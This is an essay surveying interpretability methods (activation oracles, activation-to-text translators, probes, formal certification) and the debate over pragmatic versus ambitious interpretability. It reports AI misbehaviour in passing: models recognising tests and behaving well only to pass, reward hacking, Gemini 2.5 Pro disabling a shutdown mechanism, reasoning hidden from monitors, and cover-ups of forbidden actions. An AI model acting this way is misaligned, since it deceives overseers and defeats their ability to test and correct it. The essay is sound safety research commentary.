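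The main tests used models trained to hold secret information. In one, each model had learned to give hints about a secret word without saying it. The oracle named the word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier method that used the model's internals. In another, models had learned invented facts about a hundred fictional people, and the oracle had to state them from the activations for a person's name alone. It was right about 14% of the time for three open models and 35% for Claude 3.5 Haiku. The secrets were not in the text, and the oracles had never been trained on activations from models of this kind, so these scores show that they can read something beyond the words. But the scores are low, and Karvonen and colleagues warn that the oracle often guesses wrongly, does not express uncertainty, and does not explain the mechanism behind its answers.

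An oracle may also reach a correct answer by recovering the text from the activations and then answering from the text, since most of its training consists of reconstructing nearby words. To control for this, Jakkli and colleagues collected 54 short passages that a model had written both when a problem was complete and when it lacked necessary information. The words were identical in both cases, but the activations differed. The oracle gave both members the same classification in 53 of the 54 pairs. It also reported missing information in 59% of the cases where nothing was missing.

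In other tests, about half the oracle's answers were too vague to be useful. When asked to predict a model's answer to a sum, it repeatedly gave 10 or 12, even when the right answer was −8,369. It did better with the pirate steering, which it detected at a strength of 0.15, while another model that read only the text detected no change.

In *Building Better Activation Oracles*, Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues (2026) attribute some of the poor results to how researchers read the oracles' answers. On one test of whether a model was trying to please the user, an oracle was right only 50% of the time because it tended to say "No" to everything. But when they compared pairs of cases, where the model was trying to please the user in only one, the oracle leaned more strongly towards "Yes" for the correct case in 83% of pairs. The way answers are read probably does not explain all the failures,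 since Jakkli and colleagues also ranked pairs in their own test of this behaviour and got only 60% right.

Bauer and colleagues then improved the training, mainly with questions about a model's later reasoning that are hard to answer from its earlier text. On their own set of tests, where 0 is chance, the score rose from 0.244 to 0.435. The new oracles still invent details frequently, but repeated sampling helps identify the reliable answers. On the secret-word task, single answers were right 46.6% of the time. When they asked ten times and kept only answers given at least eight times, 94.3% were right, but only 19.4% of cases produced such an answer.

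Oracles trained for particular tasks never did better than a simple probe, so an oracle is most useful when nobody knows in advance which property to look for, or has the examples to train a probe.

### Translating activations and translating back

An oracle needs a question, and the question may suggest the answer. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) removed the need for a question. They trained one copy of a model to turn an activation into a few paragraphs of text, and another to reconstruct the activation from that text. The first copy received a higher reward when the reconstruction was closer to the original.

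Their score compares the reconstruction's squared error with the squared error from always guessing the average activation. For example, if the average is (0, 0), the real activation is (3, 4) and the reconstruction is (3, 2), the squared error is 25 for the average and 4 for the reconstruction. The score is then 1 − 4/25, or 0.84. The trained systems scored between 0.6 and 0.8.

Even when the reconstruction is good, the text may not mean what it appears to mean, because the two copies could develop a private code in which unusual wording carries the information. The researchers checked for such a code by paraphrasing the texts, shuffling their points or translating them into French. The scores fell only slightly, so most of the information is probably in the ordinary meaning.

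The translations also contain many false statements, and further training did not make these less common. Some are easy to catch because they concern the text the model was reading. For a passage about Korean historical records, one translation named a chronicle that the passage did not mention. General themes were right more often than specific details, and statements that recurred in the translations of neighbouring words were right more often than those that did not. Statements about what the model is planning or has detected cannot be compared with the text, so they need other checks.

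One way to check a translation of a model's activations is to edit it. Given the opening line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", Claude Opus 4.6 usually ended the next line with "rabbit", and the translation of its activations at the end of the first line already mentioned a rabbit. The researchers replaced the rabbit with a mouse, made matching changes elsewhere in the translation, converted both versions back into activations, and steered the model with the difference. The steering worked only about half the time, making the model end the line with "mouse" or "house".

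A second experiment is more convincing because the edit did not contain the expected answer. When asked for an odd number, Opus 4.6 almost always gave an even one if its instructions included a formula that rewarded even numbers. When the researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in the translation and steered with the difference, the model gave odd numbers much more often. Random steering had less effect.

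Translations can also suggest where to look for independent evidence. An early version of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in Russian, and the translations referred to a Russian-speaking user long before the answer began. The researchers therefore suspected a fault in the training data, and they found examples there in which someone had translated the question into English but left the answer in the original language.

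Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also used translations to look for signs that Opus 4.6 had detected a test. They sampled 50 positions in each conversation and flagged the conversation if any translation referred to a test. They flagged 2 of 50 ordinary coding conversations, both of which were about designing tests. The share of conversations flagged was above 5% for 10 of 16 sets of test questions, and in seven of those sets the model never mentioned a test in its answers. Steering the model towards or away from the idea of a test moved the rate in the expected direction, and more realistic questions tended to lower it.

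These rates are useful for comparisons but are not probabilities, since sampling more positions would flag more conversations. The method can also miss cases, as in one test involving blackmail, where it flagged fewer conversations than reading the model's own words did. Still, the results matter for testing, because if a model represents test questions differently from ordinary ones, a clean test record may not apply to ordinary use, however many trials it contains.

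### Knowledge without a general theory

Researchers can check the predictions and controls from these methods one at a time. A probe has a measurable error rate on a given kind of text, and a steering vector has a measurable effect at a given strength. Translations are less reliable, and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues use them mainly to suggest hypotheses, which they then test by other means. The translators are also trained networks that lack a complete description.

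Ashby thought that an observer who cannot take in all the information about a very large system should give up trying to know the whole system and look for partial knowledge that is enough for a practical purpose. Some interpretability researchers have reached a similar view. In *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda describes his team's move from trying to reverse-engineer networks completely to work that it can judge by results on practical tasks.

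Ashby drew a comparison with an engineer who builds a bridge from girders and ignores their atoms. But engineers can rely on the properties of steel from one bridge to the next, and they know the loads and temperatures at which steel fails. No comparable theory predicts when a probe or a steering vector will stop working, so researchers have to retest it whenever the model or its inputs change.

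## Does safe use require a symbolic explanation?

If researchers have to retest a probe whenever a model changes, people who rely on that model may want something more dependable. In *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025), Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, called our ignorance of how AI systems work "essentially unprecedented in the history of technology". He thought that systems equivalent to a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" could arrive as soon as 2026 or 2027, and was very concerned about deploying them without better interpretability. He considered it "basically unacceptable for humanity to be totally ignorant of how they work". He wanted something like an MRI scan for AI, but did not demand a complete explanation, and thought that every advance towards such a scan would help.

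People took aspirin for some seventy years before the pharmacologist John Vane explained in 1971 how it relieves pain. They trusted it because they had seen its effects. But trials are weaker evidence about a language model than about a drug, because some models can detect testing and could behave differently during it.

How much a symbolic explanation matters for safe use depends on its purpose. That purpose might be to certify that a system will never do a certain thing, predict its behaviour in new conditions, detect deception, or repair a fault.

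### Opacity and purpose

In 2009 the philosopher Paul Humphreys defined opacity relative to an observer. A process is epistemically opaque to a person at a given time if the person does not know all of its epistemically relevant elements, roughly those they would need to know to understand and judge the result. It is *essentially* opaque if the person's nature makes it impossible for them ever to know all of these elements. A large language model can do a trillion multiplications in seconds, while a person doing one a second would need about 32,000 years. If every multiplication is epistemically relevant, the model is essentially opaque to people, though perhaps not to another machine.

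Humphreys linked opacity to Marr's two types of theory. Sometimes a short solution exists but the calculation has too many steps for a person to follow, and this opacity is not essential. In other cases no general solution exists, so the only way to get the answer is to calculate every step. Scientists can still trust such a calculation if it fits their background knowledge and experiments.

Greif argues that transparency comes in degrees and depends mainly on a model's purpose rather than its algorithm. One of his examples is the MONIAC, a machine from 1949 in which water flowing through tanks and pipes represents money flowing through an economy. An economist who uses it to study saving needs to know which tank holds savings, but doesn't need to know how the pump works unless it distorts the flow. Similarly, a user who can't follow a computer's calculations may still be able to learn everything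 they need to know.

Greif is writing about scientific models, whose users usually know what they want to find out. The relevant elements of a general-purpose chatbot are harder to identify, because nobody has a list of all the ways it could cause harm.

### Certifying that something never happens

For small networks, the weights are enough to certify some claims. Suppose the two-input unit with weights of 0.6 can receive any inputs from 0 to 1. If x is at most 0.6, the total is at most 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.6 × 1 = 0.96, which is below the threshold of 1, so the unit never fires. This proof covers infinitely many inputs without using "x AND y" or any other interpretation of the unit.

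In 2017 Guy Katz and colleagues used a more sophisticated version of this method on networks for an aircraft collision-avoidance system, each with 300 hidden units. They proved some properties and found counterexamples to others. They needed an exact description, but it did not have to be short or meaningful to a person. A computer could therefore, in principle, certify even an essentially opaque network.

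A short explanation becomes useful when the network is too large to check directly. Gross and colleagues found that such an explanation can shorten a proof about the network, but that leaving out any part of the network weakens the guarantee.

Certification also needs an exact statement of what must never happen. For an aircraft, this may be a condition on a few distances and speeds, but nobody has a formula that picks out every text that would help someone build a weapon. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) points out that there are no settled methods for measuring whether an AI system might try to undermine human control, and companies do not make standardised safety claims that others could cleanly verify.

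*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, a 2024 paper by David Dalrymple and colleagues, proposes requiring a mathematical model of the part of the world an AI system affects, a specification of acceptable outcomes, and a verifier that checks a proof that the system meets the specification in the model.

Suppose an AI system controls a 100-litre water tank that must not overflow. In the world model, at most 2 litres flow in each minute, and an open drain removes 5. Once a minute, a simple device reads the level and opens the drain for the next minute if the level is above 80 litres, regardless of the AI system's commands. If the reading is 80 or less, the level can reach at most 82 by the next reading. If the reading is between 80 and 82, the level falls to at most 82 + 2 − 5 = 79. The tank therefore never holds more than 82 litres.

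The best argument for this approach is that the proof does not have to explain the AI system. It explains only the tank and the safety device, which people designed to be easy to analyse. However, the proof applies to the real tank only while its model describes the tank accurately. If dirt blocks the drain so that it removes only 1 litre a minute, the level can rise by a litre each minute and reach 100 after 18 minutes.

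Critics such as Andrew Dickson (2024) doubt that anyone can build good enough models for the most serious risks. To prove that a new molecule is harmless, for example, we would need a far better model of human biology than any that exists, and better tools for finding proofs would not provide one. Proponents can reply that a model may use cautious bounds or probabilities instead of exact predictions, and that engineers already rely on such models. The British research agency ARIA has funded work on the approach for narrower settings such as electricity grids, where an adequate model is more plausible.

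Amodei hoped that looking inside a language model would achieve something similar. At present, people discover "jailbreaks", prompts that bypass a model's safeguards, only by trying them. He suggested that interpretability might make it possible to block all of them systematically. Blocking all of them would require certifying the model's behaviour, and the best descriptions leave too much of that behaviour unexplained to support this. In *Interview Neel Nanda on the race to read AI minds*, a forum post that quotes from a podcast, Nanda says he sees no realistic prospect of understanding models well enough to give such robust guarantees.

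### Predicting behaviour in new conditions

The bracket circuit in OpenAI's sparse model shows how understanding a mechanism can help with prediction. To predict that the circuit would fail on long lists, Gao and colleagues needed to explain only the part of the model's calculation that depended on the changed condition, which was the length of the text.

In *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (2025), Dan Hendrycks and Laura Hiscott doubt that mechanistic interpretability will work for complex behaviour. They argue that complex systems do not reduce to simple mechanisms, and that researchers should put more effort into higher-level methods, which study patterns spread across a whole network. Weather forecasters similarly work with pressure and temperature rather than individual molecules. If a behaviour depends on many parts at once, a higher-level description may be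 shorter and more accurate than a circuit-level one.

One difficulty is knowing when a higher-level description will stop working. Physicists know when pressure and temperature adequately describe a gas. But as Lillicrap and Kording pointed out, a network's parts are not interchangeable like the atoms of a gas, so the comparison gives little reason to expect a description of a network to be as reliable. For example, a pattern that predicts a model's answers in English may not predict them in Finnish.

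Mechanistic researchers, however, cannot assume that their own descriptions will work better in new conditions. The Google DeepMind team expected a probe built from a few readable features to outperform an ordinary probe on unfamiliar kinds of text, but this turned out to be largely false, according to *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*. A researcher can name the features a probe uses without knowing how the network computes them, and only knowledge of the computation helped with the brackets.

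Humphreys's definition requires every relevant element, which is more than a prediction like this needs. Greif's view fits better because the purpose determines which elements matter. But his view works only if someone knows what will change. If nobody has anticipated a situation the model meets, researchers cannot tell in advance which part of the mechanism to study.

### Detecting deception

Deception is the best argument for looking inside a model, because successful deception cannot be detected from behaviour. Amodei compares questioning a model to asking someone whether they are a terrorist, where the answer may be informative but is not reliable.

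Tests of Claude Sonnet 4.5 show that a model's behaviour can be badly misleading. Its measured rate of misaligned behaviour, meaning behaviour that goes against its developers' intentions, had dropped to 0%. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* reports that the model had become much better at recognising tests and behaved well in order to pass them. When researchers at Anthropic steered it away from the idea of being tested, the rate rose to about 8%. The steering worked only partly, so 8% may not be the true rate in ordinary use, but the increase showed that the 0% result was unreliable.

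The steering vector was just the difference between the model's activations on prompts about being tested and on prompts about talking to a real user. Nanda stresses that attempts to understand models almost completely contributed nothing to this result.

Probes can also monitor a model for bad behaviour as it happens. *Models know when they’re reward hacking* (2026), from the interpretability company Goodfire, describes an internal signal that accompanies reward hacking, in which a model gets a high score by cheating instead of doing the task. Goodfire built probes that detect this signal in real time. They add little computation because they reuse activations the model has already produced.

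A monitor of this kind can produce many false alarms if the behaviour is rare. Suppose that 1 in 10,000 conversations is deceptive, and that a probe flags 99% of deceptive conversations and 1% of honest ones. Among a million conversations, it will flag 99 of the 100 deceptive ones and 9,999 honest ones, so only about 1% of its alarms are real. If a second check with the same error rates examines the flagged conversations, and its mistakes are independent of the first one's, about 98 deceptive and 100 honest conversations remain, which people could then examine. Google DeepMind's interpretability team recommends this sort of arrangement, starting with probes that take little compute and following up with more resource-intensive investigation of whatever they flag.

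The probe needs correctly labelled examples of deception, which are hard to obtain because a false answer may be a mistake rather than deception. Google DeepMind's team says simple approaches to detecting deception have significant conceptual problems. A probe trained on known kinds of deception may also miss unfamiliar kinds.

Catching a model deceiving someone is therefore much easier than showing that it never does. The team describes its aim as "narrow incrimination rather than universal exoneration". Gathering enough evidence about a single incident requires knowing some of the relevant elements, while clearing the model requires knowing all of them, as in Humphreys's definition of transparency. *Whatever the Odds* (Henry 2026) quotes a similar remark by Nanda, who is optimistic about using interpretability to demonstrate misalignment but adds that "failure to do so tells us little".

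Investigators also need to find out why a model did something harmful. Google DeepMind gives the example of a model that inserts a security flaw into important monitoring code. The developers should raise the alarm if the model did this as part of a plan, whereas confusion would be much less worrying, though they should still fix the problem. An explanation of this one event need not cover the rest of the model.

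### Repairing a fault

To repair a fault, it helps to know what to change and what else the change will affect. Sometimes an investigation in ordinary language is enough, without tracing a circuit. In 2025 Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Nanda studied a test in which Gemini 2.5 Pro appeared to resist being shut down, disabling the shutdown mechanism so that it could finish its tasks. Its written reasoning suggested that it was confused about which instruction took priority. When they stated clearly that allowing the shutdown came first, the model stopped disabling the mechanism.

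Other faults come from the training data. When Claude answered English questions in Russian, for instance, the remedy was to look for mistranslated examples in that data.

When better data are hard to get, researchers can use a network's internal states to influence what it learns. In preventative steering, they add the activations for an unwanted trait during training and remove them afterwards. To see why this might work, suppose the training examples reward a total activation of 1 in the unwanted direction. Without steering, training adjusts the weights until they supply the whole 1. If the researchers add the 1 themselves, the weights don't have to supply any of it, and the trait disappears when they stop steering.

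The repair requires a direction that represents the trait, but not an explanation of how the network produces the trait. Google DeepMind's team warns that enough training pressure can defeat all such methods, and says that anyone who proposes one should compare it with using better data.

Leo Gao, who led the work on sparse models, argues for deeper understanding in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* (2025). On his view, less ambitious methods can fix a symptom without fixing its cause. He compares them to looking for a software bug by printing a few values at a time, where each attempt gives the programmer a little information that may be misleading. A debugger shows the program's state as it runs and may reveal that several of the programmer's assumptions were wrong.

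This is a good argument when the cause is unknown and the fault is serious. But a programmer does not usually read an entire program to fix one bug, and a debugger is useful partly because the programmer wrote the code it displays. A debugger for a trained network would also have to produce the readable code.

### Two laboratories change course

In December 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team announced a shift from complete reverse-engineering to practical tasks. The team now starts with a goal, such as stopping a model from detecting that it is being tested, and chooses a "proxy task" that researchers can measure today and that should indicate progress towards that goal.

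*A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* explains this decision partly through the team's experience with sparse autoencoders, which break a model's activations into features. The researchers had spent much of 2024 improving how accurately the features rebuilt the activations, but they could not tell how useful a given improvement was. They learned more once they tried the features on practical tasks. Nanda reports that sparse autoencoders were good at suggesting unexpected hypotheses, but did worse than simple probes and steering vectors when researchers already knew which concept they were looking for.

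A year later Anthropic's team described a similar change. Jack Lindsey (2026) writes in *Interpretability team priorities update* that the team's main aim used to be a full understanding of a model's mechanisms, and that the team now puts more effort into work that could improve safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months.

Reading a model's written reasoning may become less effective as a safeguard. Anthropic found that Claude Mythos 5.2 was much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI reported that the reasoning of GPT-6 Astra was harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. AI systems have also carried out cyberattacks on real people and systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions, so investigators need to know what led to these incidents.

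Tools that translate activations into text are now the basis of monitors that Anthropic runs on models in use, but Lindsey says they are not yet reliable enough to be a primary line of defence. Amodei's goal was for interpretability to "reliably detect most model problems" by 2027, and Lindsey's update appeared less than a month before that year began. Amodei also forecast a true "MRI for AI" within five to ten years, which could still happen.

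*The pragmatic interpretability trap*, a forum post, objects that measuring progress by practical tasks will crowd out understanding, because research that loses to a simple baseline gets dropped even if it would have explained more. The post also argues that a text translator can invent the thoughts it is supposed to monitor. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found false statements in their translations, which makes this a serious worry, although they also confirmed several important findings by other means.

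One commenter on Google DeepMind's post objected more broadly that researchers who pursue only work with a foreseeable benefit may miss the most important discoveries, since Newton and Darwin could hardly have predicted the uses of their theories before inventing them. Others replied that most progress comes from many limited improvements. Both claims could be true. The disagreement is partly about time, because a theory that takes thirty years to develop will not help anyone decide whether to release a model next month.

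Gao's second argument for complete explanations is that future systems may be very different from present ones, and researchers who understand why a safety method works have a better chance of knowing whether it will still work. Google DeepMind's team does not rule out that the ambitious approach will succeed with more time and investment, and does not want everyone to abandon it. OpenAI calls its own work on sparse models "a very ambitious bet".

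The prospects for that bet may be better than they looked in 2025. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (2026), Nick Cammarata argues that researchers were wrong to conclude that networks pack unrelated concepts into the same units. In a preliminary audit of Qwen3-32B, an open language model, Goodfire treated the positive and negative activity of a unit as separate signals. It estimated that about 90% of the signals it examined had one main function, about 7% had two related functions, and only about 2–4% were not yet understood. In a 2023 project that Cammarata had started at OpenAI, about 1.7% of units were interpretable by the most generous measure.

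The two percentages come from different models and methods, and Cammarata says the new one depends on what counts as one job. He presents his conclusion as a working hypothesis. If it is right, researchers may be able to study a network's own units instead of training a second network to find features. They would still have to work out how the units combine to produce behaviour.

The pseudonymous author testingthewaters (2026) recalls, in a response titled *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, that one original reason for this research was that models can behave in new ways in unexpected situations. A label based on the texts that activate a unit may be correct for every text in the sample and still omit what the unit does with a kind of text that nobody included, which is the kind that matters for certification or for ruling out deception.
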